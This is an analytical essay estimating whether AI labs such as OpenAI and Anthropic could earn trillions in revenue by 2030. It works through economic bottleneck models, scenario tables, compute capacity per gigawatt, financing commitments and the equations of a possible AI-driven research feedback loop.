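Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, is the best-known proponent of the view that scarce kinds of work will limit the gains from AI. A bottleneck is an input that stays scarce and limits total output however abundant other inputs become. In his talk *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones calls bottlenecks "weak links", because making 17 of a chain's 20 links infinitely strong does little good if the other three can still break.

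Jones gives the example of radiologists. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training them because software would soon read scans better than they could. There are now more radiologists than in 2016, and they earn more. Reading scans is only part of the job, and making that part cheaper can make the rest more valuable.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, calculate how much the economy would gain if machines became infinitely productive at some of its tasks and nothing else changed. If those tasks receive a share s of all spending, output is multiplied by:

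(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software is about 2 percent of US output. At an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, an infinite supply of software would raise that output by only 2 percent. Jones and Tonetti then suppose that cognitive work receives a third of all spending. Infinite productivity in that third would raise output by 50 percent at an elasticity of 0.5, but by only about 18 percent at 0.3, the value they prefer. At 0.75, output would more than triple.

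The 50 percent figure is almost exactly what Barnett's formula gives if no displaced workers find new jobs. The two sides use nearly the same mathematics and disagree only about the share of displaced workers who find new jobs.

Jones's evidence on computers is more directly relevant to revenue. A phone now contains about 100 million times as many transistors as a comparable device could in the early 1970s. Yet computers and software have accounted for roughly 3 to 4.5 percent of US output since the mid-1980s, because prices fell about as fast as use grew. If AI followed this pattern, it would transform daily life, but its developers would never earn a large share of national income.

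AI companies could earn trillions of dollars even if economic growth is modest. Jones uses computers as a precedent for modest growth, and computers earn 4 percent of output in the United States. If AI work earned the same share of world output, that would be $4.8 trillion. OpenAI and Anthropic would need about a third of it to earn three times their combined targets, which is $1.65 trillion, or about 1.4 percent of today's world output.

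### How low is the elasticity?

Barnett's case for a high elasticity rests partly on the pandemic. US output fell by only 9.2 percent between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, even though about a third of workers switched to remote work and millions of others left the labour force. Barnett reasons that the fall should have been much larger if remote work were a poor replacement for on-site work. Fitting the formula to US data gives an elasticity of 12.9, which Barnett says to take with "a huge grain of salt".

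That caution is justified, because the pandemic mostly changed where people worked. An accountant who started working from home went on doing accounts. This shows that many tasks don't need an office, but it is little evidence about whether more accounting could make up for fewer builders. Barnett acknowledges this kind of explanation and replies that it would imply a larger remote share of work, so automating that share would still have a large effect. That may be right about output, but AI's income depends on the elasticity as well as the share.

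The other evidence for a high elasticity comes from studies of workers with and without a college education. Barnett cites a review of 72 studies containing 682 estimates, most of them between 1 and 3. Correcting for journals' tendency to publish low estimates would raise the typical value to about 4. This is better evidence, but it comes from modest changes in the mix of workers, and firms that can find work for 20 percent more graduates may not be able to find it for a hundred times as many.

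Jones and Tonetti's low figure has a similar weakness. It describes how single tasks combine, and firms can often reorganise whole jobs more freely than they can replace one task with another. For example, they could design buildings that need fewer builders or sell more products that need no physical work. An elasticity somewhat below 1 seems more plausible to me than 10 for the next few years, rising later as firms learn to use cheap cognitive work.

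Some critics think Jones and Tonetti's bottlenecks are real but won't last. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to how seriously each group takes these constraints. In Jones and Tonetti's fastest simulation, growth reaches 13 percent a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) predicts that AI will automate work sooner, raising growth to at least 30 percent by then.

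In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, growth depends heavily on that timing. If automation continues at its historical pace across US business, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If the whole economy starts to automate as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until around 2060. Growth explodes only if machines also take over the last tasks. If people remain essential for 5 percent of tasks, such as calming a confused dementia patient at night, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.3, infinite productivity in the other 95 percent would multiply output by less than four.

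The economists have the better argument about revenue around 2030. Jones expects AI to be transformative eventually, but Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) summarises his position as rapid progress in AI with a modest effect on growth in the medium term. A critic who thinks robots will remove the physical bottlenecks by 2040 could still accept that the effect on growth will be modest in 2030.

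### What happens once AI can do everything

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) studies the far end of this process. Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, assumes that AI can do any valuable work, including physical work, given enough computing power, and that computing power grows without limit. Some work, such as producing food and energy, is a bottleneck, meaning the economy can keep growing only if the supply of that work grows or its value rises without limit. Other work is supplementary, meaning the economy can grow without more of it. Restrepo suggests hospitality and the arts as possible examples.

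In this economy, AI eventually takes part in all bottleneck work. If people did some of it alone, their output would stay roughly fixed while everything else grew, and it would pay to move computing power into that work. If all work is a bottleneck, output in the long run is:

Output = price of computing × (computing power + human work measured in computing power)

Computing power is worth little without people to complement it until AI can do everything they do. After that, it adds to output on its own. Wages then equal the cost of the computing power needed to replace each worker, so they stop rising with the economy. As computing power grows, its share of income approaches 100 percent.

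In Restrepo's result, unlike in the farming example, AI revenue doesn't collapse when AI becomes abundant, because there is no scarce human work left for the income to go to. But the income goes to the owners of computing power, so a lab that rents all its chips may keep little of it as profit. The income would still count as the lab's revenue if customers bought their computing through the lab. Restrepo also gives no date for this outcome, so the result is a poor guide to 2030.

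### Models in which investment responds

Barnett's calculation compares two economies without modeling the transition between them. Epoch AI's GATE model, published in 2025, simulates that transition year by year. It has three parts. The first calculates AI capability from spending on chips and research, the second uses that capability to calculate the share of tasks AI can do, and the third calculates output and how much of it people invest. More investment leads to more automation, which raises output and pays for further investment.

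In GATE's standard runs, growth becomes explosive as AI takes over more work, and investors who foresee this spend far more on AI than companies did in 2025. Labs would then have large sales during the build-up as well as after it. The results depend heavily on how much computing power automating each task takes, which nobody has measured for most jobs.

In September 2026, the Anthropic Institute, the lab's research arm for AI's effects on society, published a more cautious model. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) calculates what AI would do to the US economy by the start of 2030 under three sets of assumptions. Jones, who has also written about weak links, is one of the five authors, and the model uses an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between tasks.

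Korinek and colleagues divide workers into a cognitive group, which includes managers, professionals, salespeople and office staff, and everyone else. AI can affect only the cognitive group, which has 62 percent of jobs. For each scenario, they choose how many tasks AI can do, how often firms use it for those tasks, how much cheaper it makes the work, and how often it replaces workers instead of helping them. They also choose how many new tasks appear for people and how easily displaced workers find other jobs. They don't assign probabilities to the scenarios.

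| US economy at the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Part of this in which AI replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Cost of a task with AI, compared with a person alone | 74% | 64% | 45% |
| Output compared with an economy without AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
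| Labour's share of income (60% before AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment rate | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Even in the extreme scenario, growth is only about half as fast as explosive growth. AI's effect on research adds very little to growth in any scenario, partly because research still needs physical work and partly because new ideas take decades to raise output. Korinek and colleagues note that their model leaves out some of the ways AI research could accelerate itself, so their estimate of this effect is probably too low.

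They also asked 10,980 US adults the main questions. The median answers implied an economy close to the substantial scenario, with output 8.6 percent higher than without AI. But answers varied widely, and about 30 percent of respondents expected AI to save no time at all, even on tasks that suit it.

### How much revenue would each scenario allow?

Korinek and colleagues give no figures for AI revenue, so I estimate it below from their equations and a guess about how much of the money reaches developers.

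In the extreme scenario, AI replaces workers in 27 percent of tasks (90 percent of 30 percent). People doing those tasks used to earn 16 percent of national output (60 percent × 27 percent). AI does them at 45 percent of the old cost. At an elasticity of 0.5, the share of spending that goes to a group of tasks is proportional to the square root of their relative cost, so the 16 percent shrinks to about 11 percent. A rise in the return on capital increases it to nearly 12 percent.

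The US economy now produces about $32.5 trillion a year. It would be 40 percent larger in this scenario, so Americans would spend about $5.3 trillion a year on work that AI does in place of people. The same calculation gives $1.7 trillion in the substantial scenario and $0.4 trillion in the modest one.

Not all of this spending would reach the developers, but they also sell abroad. If the rest of the world spent as much as the United States, and half of the total reached developers, their revenue would equal US spending, which is $0.4 trillion in the modest scenario, $1.7 trillion in the substantial one and $5.3 trillion in the extreme one. In the modest scenario, OpenAI and Anthropic would miss their combined targets of $550 billion even if they made every sale. They would earn roughly three times those targets if they made every sale in the substantial scenario, or only a third of sales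 in the extreme one.

A high-revenue scenario may not require anything like explosive growth. In the substantial scenario, the economy grows by 5.4 percent a year, a little faster than at the peak of the dot-com boom, and unemployment stays below 5 percent.

Applying the same method to mid-2026 gives developers revenue of $0.12 trillion to $0.2 trillion, depending on the scenario. OpenAI and Anthropic together had a run rate of roughly $0.1 trillion at the time, so the method isn't far off. Some of this agreement must be luck, because the estimate, like the wage-based formula, leaves out what people pay for AI that only helps them with their work.

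The weakest assumption is that AI work costs 45 to 74 percent of what a person costs, which is far above what the labs now charge for many tasks. If AI did the same tasks in the extreme scenario at 2 percent of the old cost, its share of US output would fall from nearly 12 percent to between 2 and 3 percent, though a larger economy would make up for part of the loss. The trillions in revenue in the substantial scenario are even more vulnerable to a price war, because they only just reach the threshold.

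The extreme scenario also needs an implausible amount of investment. The US capital stock ends up 56 percent larger than it would be without AI. Capital is normally worth about three and a half years of output, so the increase is worth almost two years, or roughly $68 trillion. Building it between mid-2026 and the start of 2030 would take nearly $20 trillion a year on top of ordinary investment, or about 60 percent of current US output. Foreign investors could supply some of the money, but not on that scale.

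Korinek and colleagues also test what happens if capital is harder to add. Under their least generous assumption, the extreme scenario raises output by 21 percent instead of 32 percent, and the average wage is 9 percent lower than it would be without AI. Even then, the scenario needs about 60 percent as much new capital as the original version. I would therefore treat the extreme scenario as an illustration of what widespread automation might do in the 2030s.

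### Could displaced workers still buy the output?

A common objection to forecasts like these is that workers are also customers. If AI takes the jobs of millions of office workers, those workers will spend less, so companies will sell less and have less money to spend on AI.

Taken literally, the objection leaves out the fact that whatever a company earns from selling its output becomes someone's income, either as wages or as a return to owners. In the extreme scenario, total labour income in 2030 is almost exactly what it would have been without AI, while capital income is 81 percent higher. Cognitive workers as a group earn 31 percent less, but electricians, nurses' aides and other workers outside that group together gain nearly as much as cognitive workers lose. The country's total income is a third higher, so it can afford to buy a third more output.

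Restrepo has a more general argument that workers as a group wouldn't become poorer. If some of them set up a zone without AI and kept producing as before, they would earn what they used to. If wages outside the zone were lower than that, moving people into it would raise total output, which can't happen in a competitive economy that already uses its workers efficiently. So total wages can't fall below their old level. The argument fails if the zone needs land, energy or other scarce resources that AI companies are also bidding for, and it doesn't rule out lower wages for particular groups of workers.

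A more serious version of the objection is that owners of capital tend to be rich, and rich people save more of each extra dollar than office workers do. If they saved the new income and nobody borrowed it to invest, total spending would fall. In the extreme scenario, however, the economy needs an enormous amount of investment, so owners of capital would be more likely to save too little than too much. Their savings would pay for data centres, power stations and the people who build them.

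The danger is greater if layoffs come before the investment. In the model, cognitive workers earn about 37 percent of US output, so a 31 percent fall in their income would equal nearly 12 percent of output. That is more than the total fall in US output in early 2020, although it would be spread over several years. Households might also cut their spending as soon as they began to fear losing their jobs.

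The Anthropic Institute's scenarios don't show how bad this would be, because they exclude recessions and the possibility that job losses weaken spending and lead to layoffs elsewhere. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* points this out, and Korinek and colleagues acknowledge it. They calculate that transfers of about 9 percent of output would keep cognitive workers' income at what it would be without AI and still leave everyone else more than 20 percent better off. But governments have never made transfers that large in response to a new technology, and past experience gives little reason to expect them to act before a recession has begun.

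A recession could easily make the labs miss a target for a particular year, especially one as close as 2028. It would be less likely to hold their revenue down for a decade, because companies under pressure to cut costs would have more reason to replace expensive work with cheaper AI.

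## Could there be enough computing power to earn trillions?

The estimates so far start from what customers might pay for AI work. But the labs can sell that work only if they have enough chips to run their models, which gives a second way to size their revenue:

Revenue = computing capacity × revenue per gigawatt

The industry measures computing capacity by the electrical power it draws. One gigawatt would supply about 800,000 average American homes. Revenue per gigawatt is a lab's annual revenue divided by the power drawn by all the capacity it uses. That includes capacity for research, which took about half of OpenAI's computing capacity in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). OpenAI's revenue per gigawatt would therefore have been about twice as high if it counted only the capacity that served customers.

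### What a gigawatt earns

The most useful figures are in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026), in which OpenAI's finance chief reports the company's computing capacity and revenue run rate for three years. The ratio between them hardly changes.

| Lab and date | Capacity (gigawatts) | Run rate | Revenue per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | 0.2 | $2 billion | $10 billion |
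| OpenAI, 2024 | 0.6 | $6 billion | $10 billion |
| OpenAI, 2025 | 1.9 | Over $20 billion | About $10.5 billion |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | About 4.8 | About $50 billion | About $10 billion |
| Anthropic, end of 2025 | About 1.4 | $9 billion | About $6 billion |
| Anthropic, October 2026 | About 4.4 | $81 billion | About $18 billion |

The 2026 capacities are estimates. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites outside forecasts that each lab will have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of the year, and the table assumes steady growth towards the middle of that range. Anthropic's 1.4 gigawatts for 2025 comes from an OpenAI memo to its investors. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives a plausible range of 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts.

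Anthropic's accounts support the $18 billion figure. Tunguz's *Revenue per megawatt* quotes an interview in which Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, puts the cost of computing at $10 billion to $15 billion per gigawatt. Anthropic spent 58 cents of each dollar of revenue on computing in the third quarter, so each gigawatt should have earned between $17 billion and $26 billion. Patel also says Anthropic's revenue has been as high as $50 billion per gigawatt, but that probably counts only the capacity that serves customers, because he compares it with spending on that capacity alone.

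Mixing dates can produce a much higher ratio. AI After Hours' *OpenAI vs Anthropic* divides revenue from April 2026 by capacity from 2025, which gives $21.4 billion per gigawatt for Anthropic and $12.6 billion for OpenAI. The newsletter acknowledges the mismatch but argues that capacity on this scale doesn't double overnight. But at OpenAI's usual pace of tripling every year, capacity grows by about 44 percent in four months, which would lower OpenAI's figure to less than $9 billion.

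Friar concludes from the steady ratio that computing power has limited OpenAI's revenue, and that more of it would have brought in customers faster. This may be true, but the ratio is weak evidence for it, because a company that rents capacity in proportion to its sales would have a steady ratio even if demand limited its revenue. Anthropic's ratio also roughly tripled in ten months, so the ratio can change.

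### The capacity that trillions would need

At $10 billion per gigawatt, revenue of $2 trillion would take 200 gigawatts. At Anthropic's recent $18 billion, it would take about 110.

The whole world had far less than that at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips then in operation had the computing power of about 16 million H100s, an Nvidia chip used as a standard unit. A gigawatt ran about 945,000 of these units, so the world had about 17 gigawatts.

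Emberson finds in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that this capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The electrical power needed to run it grows more slowly, because newer chips do more computation per watt. When OpenAI tripled its electrical power, for example, its computing power roughly quadrupled. If the world's AI computing power tripled in 2026, the electrical power needed to run it grew about 2.25-fold, to nearly 40 gigawatts.

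At that pace, world capacity would pass 200 gigawatts around the end of 2028. Labs that used half of all capacity would have 200 gigawatts by late 2029.

The pace can't last much longer than that. It would bring the world's total to nearly 1,000 gigawatts by the end of 2030, with more than 500 added that year. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that a gigawatt can cost as much as $50 billion, according to The Information. At that price, construction in 2030 would cost more than $25 trillion, or over a fifth of today's world output. The consulting firm McKinsey projects that demand for data centres could reach 156 gigawatts by 2030, less than a sixth of what the trend implies.

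The labs' own plans are smaller still. OpenAI has told investors that it plans to have 30 gigawatts by 2030 and expects Anthropic to have 7 to 8 gigawatts by the end of 2027, according to Blockport's *OpenAI says 1.9 GW compute; Anthropic cites deals, $30B*. The projection for Anthropic may well be too low, because OpenAI wanted to show investors that it was ahead and Anthropic has signed large contracts since.

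If Anthropic matches OpenAI's computing capacity, and the two labs have 60 gigawatts in total in 2030, they would need to earn about $9 billion per gigawatt to meet their combined revenue targets of $550 billion. That is less than the $14 billion per gigawatt they earn now. Earning three times their targets would require about $28 billion per gigawatt, and earning $2 trillion would require $33 billion. With the capacity already planned, a high-revenue scenario requires each gigawatt to earn about twice what it does today.

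Anthropic's threshold for 2028 is harder to reach. Even with 20 gigawatts that year, more than double OpenAI's projection for the end of 2027, Anthropic would need to earn $30 billion per gigawatt to reach $600 billion.

### What could raise revenue per gigawatt

More efficient chips and models let a gigawatt do more work. Li finds in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, grew 4.6-fold while raw computing power grew only 2.6-fold. Agents depend heavily on how fast chips can move data in and out of memory, which raw computing power doesn't measure.

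However, efficiency alone hasn't raised revenue per gigawatt. OpenAI's chips and models improved enormously between 2023 and 2025, but each gigawatt still earned about $10 billion. Customers received most of the benefit, through lower prices and free use of better models. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any other transformative technology. For a lab to earn more from each gigawatt, the amount of work that gigawatt does must grow by a larger factor than the price of the work falls.

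Selling more valuable work seems a better explanation for Anthropic's rise. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) suggests that the labs' revenue surged in 2026 because coding agents became good enough around the time Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. If so, the surge could fade once most programmers have adopted coding agents. It could also repeat if agents became good enough for other office work. Together, the two labs would need to earn about 50 percent more per gigawatt than Anthropic does now, a smaller increase than Anthropic achieved in 2026.

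A shortage of chips could raise prices too. Epoch AI reports that hourly rental prices for AI chips rose about 30 percent in 2026, with OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause. Prices of older chips normally fall as better ones arrive. *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute*, a summary of an interview with Patel, describes a forecast that the price of renting an H100 would fall from $2 an hour in 2024 to $1 in 2026. Patel argues that the shortage has reversed this trend because newer models earn more on the same chip.

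However, the effect on the labs' revenue is modest for this scenario. If the labs passed on a 30 percent increase in full and lost no customers, revenue per gigawatt would rise from $14 billion to about $18 billion. It would still have to rise by about another 50 percent to reach $28 billion.

### How many AI workers could a gigawatt run?

Another way to judge these figures is to ask how much human work a gigawatt could replace. In this estimate, one AI worker is enough computing power to do what a professional does in a working year of 2,000 hours. The calculation has three steps:

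1. A current Nvidia chip, the GB300, draws about 2.2 kilowatts including its share of the other equipment, so a gigawatt runs about 450,000 chips.
2. If each chip writes 150 tokens a second and is busy 60 percent of the time, the gigawatt writes about 1.3 quadrillion tokens a year.
3. If a task that takes a professional seven hours needs 200,000 written tokens, as in the earlier example, a year's work needs 57 million.

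Dividing the second result by the third gives 22 million AI workers. The power figures come from Epoch AI, but the speed, the busy time and the tokens per task are guesses. The guess about tokens per task matters most, because an agent that plans, checks its work and starts again after mistakes could easily use ten or a hundred times as many tokens.

The table assumes that the whole gigawatt serves customers. If half of capacity goes to research, today's revenue is about $28 billion per gigawatt serving customers, and the third column divides this by the number of workers. The last two columns show what the gigawatt would earn if a professional costs $100,000 a year and customers pay 6 or 20 percent of that for AI.

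| Tokens written per seven-hour task | AI workers per gigawatt | Revenue per worker today | Gigawatt's revenue at 6% of the wage | Gigawatt's revenue at 20% of the wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 22 million | $1,300 | $134 billion | $446 billion |
| 2 million | 2.2 million | $13,000 | $13 billion | $45 billion |
| 20 million | 0.22 million | $130,000 | $1.3 billion | $4.5 billion |

In the bottom row, labs would have to charge more for an AI worker than a person costs just to match today's revenue, so customers would use AI only for unusually valuable work. In the top row, the labs have so much capacity that competition would probably push the price far below 6 percent. At the top row's efficiency, the earlier example, in which AI did 90 percent of the world's remote work, would need only about 8 gigawatts.

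In the middle row, a price of 6 percent of the wage would barely cover the cost of renting computing power, which is $10 billion to $15 billion a year per gigawatt. At 20 percent, 30 gigawatts of customer capacity, half of the 60 gigawatts in the example, would earn about $1.3 trillion. That is not far short of $1.65 trillion, which is three times the two labs' targets.

Published estimates vary about as widely. Li and Bye (2026) calculate in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* that chips produced from 2025 through 2027 could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents using the most capable models. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* gives the range as 33 million to 171 million at once. Under the assumptions above, each chip could run three agents writing 50 tokens a second, so 80 gigawatts would support about 108 million agents. The chips produced from 2025 through 2027 might draw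 roughly that much power if recent growth continues.

01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), a post on a personal blog, estimates that the world's computing power could support only 6.8 million "digital employees", but that each could write as much code and text as 10 to 100 people. An agent that has to click through ordinary office software is no faster than a person and needs 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps. A gigawatt of computing power could therefore replace far more programmers than booking clerks, at least until software companies redesign their products for agents.

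### What the companies have committed

Companies order computing capacity long before they need it, so their contracts are some evidence of how much they expect to sell. Anthropic has promised to pay $900.9 billion for purchases and leases, mostly of computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest is due between 2031 and 2045.

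Other totals for the same company range from about $540 billion to $895 billion. Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) explains that the filing lists several overlapping kinds of obligation, so writers have added up different ones. The obligations still clearly grew in the first half of 2026, when Anthropic's minimum purchases rose from $54.6 billion to about $265.6 billion and its leases that had not yet started rose from $50.2 billion to $321.4 billion.

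These sums fit Anthropic's target rather than a high-revenue scenario. The payments due between the end of the first 12 months and the end of 2030 average about $117 billion a year. If Anthropic kept spending 58 cents of each dollar of revenue on computing, it would need about $200 billion a year in revenue to cover them, almost exactly its implied target for 2028.

But the contracted capacity may be closer to the minimum Anthropic thinks it will need than to the amount it expects to need. In December 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company plans around a slow-growth scenario near the 10th percentile, which it expects to beat about nine times out of ten. Too little capacity would send customers to competitors, but too much could leave Anthropic unable to pay for it. However, Anthropic signed most of its contracts after Amodei said this, and may have become less cautious.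 Mowshowitz expects it to need still more capacity.

OpenAI's computing plans are also consistent with its revenue target. With 30 gigawatts and revenue of $350 billion, it would earn just under $12 billion per gigawatt, only slightly more than it has earned per gigawatt each year since 2023. Renting that much capacity would cost $300 billion to $450 billion a year, so OpenAI would make little or no profit unless computing became cheaper or revenue exceeded the target. RTÉ reports that OpenAI aims to spend about $600 billion on computing up to 2030. That averages about $120 billion a year, enough for roughly 10 gigawatts at today's cost, so OpenAI presumably expects either computing to become much cheaper or most of the 30 gigawatts to arrive late in that period.

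Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle have promised even more. By late October 2026, they had committed over $3 trillion to future spending, according to a Bloomberg count that The Next Web reported. At $50 billion per gigawatt, this would pay for 60 gigawatts. The true number must be lower, because the total includes energy, leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI. These companies also use much of their capacity for advertising, video recommendations and other customers. If OpenAI and Anthropic got half of the 60 gigawatts, they could add about $430 billion to their revenue at their current combined revenue per gigawatt, which would just about bring them to their targets.

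### Power, chips and money

Power is the slowest input to supply. Anthropic buys computing 12 to 18 months before it becomes available and leases some of its chips for five years, but some of its contracts for power and data centres last 20 years. Global Data Center Hub therefore considers power the tightest limit on Anthropic's expansion. Developers won't build a gas plant for a data centre unless somebody commits to decades of payments, and a lab that has existed for only a few years is a risky customer.

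Builders have nonetheless found ways to add power quickly. Some of Anthropic's planned sites will burn natural gas on the premises instead of waiting for a grid connection. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Several developers can also build at once, as they are for Anthropic at five US sites totaling 1.43 gigawatts. Local opposition could slow construction. Ruppel (2026), in *Digital Power Digest*, lists strain on the grid, public backlash and new rules in Pennsylvania as binding constraints.

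The main shortage in chip production is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of spending on AI chip components rose from 52 percent in early 2024 to 63 percent by the end of 2025. Memory makers can build more factories, but doing so takes years.

For now the labs can increase their computing power faster than chip production grows by taking capacity from other users. OpenAI and Anthropic had only 15 to 20 percent of the world's operating AI capacity at the end of 2025. In an illustration by Epoch AI, two labs start with 20 percent and quadruple their computing power each year while the world's triples. They would have 40 percent after two and a half years and about 80 percent after five. After that, their computing power could grow only as fast as the industry's. For the labs to keep quadrupling theirs, the world would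 have to more than double its spending on AI chips and data centres every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had already begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

Raising money has been easier than one might expect. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how investors provided nearly $50 billion of debt for Anthropic's expansion. The company's revenue run rate was below $9 billion when it announced the expansion. Lenders committed $34.5 billion to buy more than one gigawatt of Google's chips and $15.2 billion to build the five data centres. The total is about $45 billion per gigawatt, close to Huang's figure.

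The lenders weren't relying only on Anthropic to repay them. Separate companies own the chips and lease them to Anthropic, and the lenders can claim the chips if Anthropic stops paying. Broadcom, which helps make the chips, also guarantees $30 billion of the debt. Investors charged 5.75 percent interest on most of the guaranteed debt and 8.5 percent on the $4.5 billion without a guarantee, partly because its lenders would be repaid last. Broadcom and two investment firms, Apollo and Blackstone, want to finance more than 20 gigawatts of computing capacity the same way through 2028.

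Guarantees make borrowing cheaper, but the labs must still earn enough to pay for the computing capacity they rent. Some of Anthropic's contracts require payment even for capacity it doesn't use, but its customers can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Between 2026 and 2030, OpenAI expects to spend $278 billion more than it takes in, according to a Financial Times report cited by Sacra. A bad year at either lab would make lenders more cautious with both, and Broadcom can't guarantee every borrower's debt.

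Expanding from about 10 gigawatts today to 60 would cost about $2.5 trillion, or roughly $600 billion a year until the end of 2030. Total spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year, so the labs could reach 60 gigawatts by taking a larger share of that spending. Expanding to 200 gigawatts would cost about $9.5 trillion, or $2.4 trillion a year for these two labs alone. Investors might provide that much if AI were already earning trillions, but they are unlikely to do so before then.

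Trillions in revenue by 2030 would therefore have to come mostly from earning more per gigawatt, at least at first. Higher earnings would attract investment in more capacity, but that capacity would take time to arrive. Because Anthropic has to arrange computing 12 to 18 months ahead, it would need to order capacity for the middle of 2030 by about the middle of 2029 at the latest. Work on sites that need new power plants would have to start earlier.

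## Could AI that improves AI bring the revenue sooner?

The estimates so far assume that AI progresses at a given pace. But the labs' researchers now hand much of their work to AI, and if that sped up research enough, models that could do most remote work might arrive years earlier. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems speed up AI research so much that each advance speeds up the next. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine better than people at all intellectual work could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one.

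I. J. Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. Economists are less sure, because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. AI progress speeds up only if AI adds research effort faster than the research gets harder.

### The feedback equation

The standard equation for research comes from a 1995 paper by Charles Jones, the economist who also wrote about weak links. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains how to apply it to AI:

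dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1 − β)

A is the efficiency of AI software, or how much work it does with a given amount of computing power, and dA/dt is how fast that efficiency improves. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for how productive that labour is. λ accounts for duplicated effort and is at most 1. If λ is 0.8, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 74 percent faster. β is above 0 and measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

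When people do the research, dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate of δ L^λ A^(−β). This rate falls as A rises, so labs have to keep hiring to maintain it.

If AI does all the research, the amount of labour depends on how many AI researchers the labs can run. That is computing power, C, multiplied by efficiency, so L = CA. Substituting this into the first equation gives:

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1 + λ − β)

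The growth rate is now δ C^λ A^(λ − β). With computing power fixed, how growth changes over time depends on whether λ is larger than β. If λ is larger, each improvement makes the next one come faster, and in the equation efficiency reaches infinity on a finite date. If λ equals β, growth is steady. If λ is smaller, progress slows down even though AI is doing all the work.

Suppose AI takes over the research and efficiency doubles in the first 12 months. If λ is 0.8 and β is 0.5, each doubling raises the growth rate by 23 percent, so the second doubling takes 9.7 months and the tenth takes less than two. The ten doublings take less than five years in total and make AI about 1,000 times as efficient.

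If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.8, each doubling takes 23 percent longer than the one before. The tenth doubling takes six and a half years, and all ten together take 30 years.

Ord expects the equation to stop fitting long before efficiency becomes infinite, as software approaches some physical or practical limit. The equation can still describe the years before that, which are the ones that matter for revenue.

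### Why published values of r differ

Researchers often reduce the condition for an explosion to a single number, r, which must be above 1, but they define r in different ways. Ord's r is the exponent on A in the last equation, 1 + λ − β. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses λη/β, where η is the percentage by which AI's research output per unit of computing rises when AI technology advances by 1 percent. If efficiency is the measure of technology, η is 1 and r is λ/β.

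Both versions of r equal 1 when λ equals β, but they differ everywhere else. The explosive example above has an r of 1.3 by Ord's definition and 1.6 by Tadepalli's, and the slowing one has 0.7 and about 0.6. Two papers can therefore report different values of r for the same scenario.

The ratio λ/β is more useful for measurement because it can be estimated from past growth. While human researchers keep efficiency growing steadily, its growth rate is λ/β times the growth rate of research effort. So, as Epoch AI explains, if efficiency has grown faster than research effort, the conventional model predicts an explosion once AI does the research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* concluded that efficiency probably has grown faster, and that once AI does the research, it could improve dramatically within months on the same chips.

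However, Tadepalli estimates that efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold, which makes r 1.07, only slightly above 1. Other central estimates in Tadepalli's review run from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models. The 95 percent range for Tadepalli's own estimate is 0.45 to 2.52, so the historical data can't show whether r for AI research is above or below 1.

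### Computing power as a bottleneck

The derivation assumes that research needs only thinking, but AI researchers also test ideas by training many trial models, which takes a lot of chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that such experiments used 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 and final training runs used the rest.

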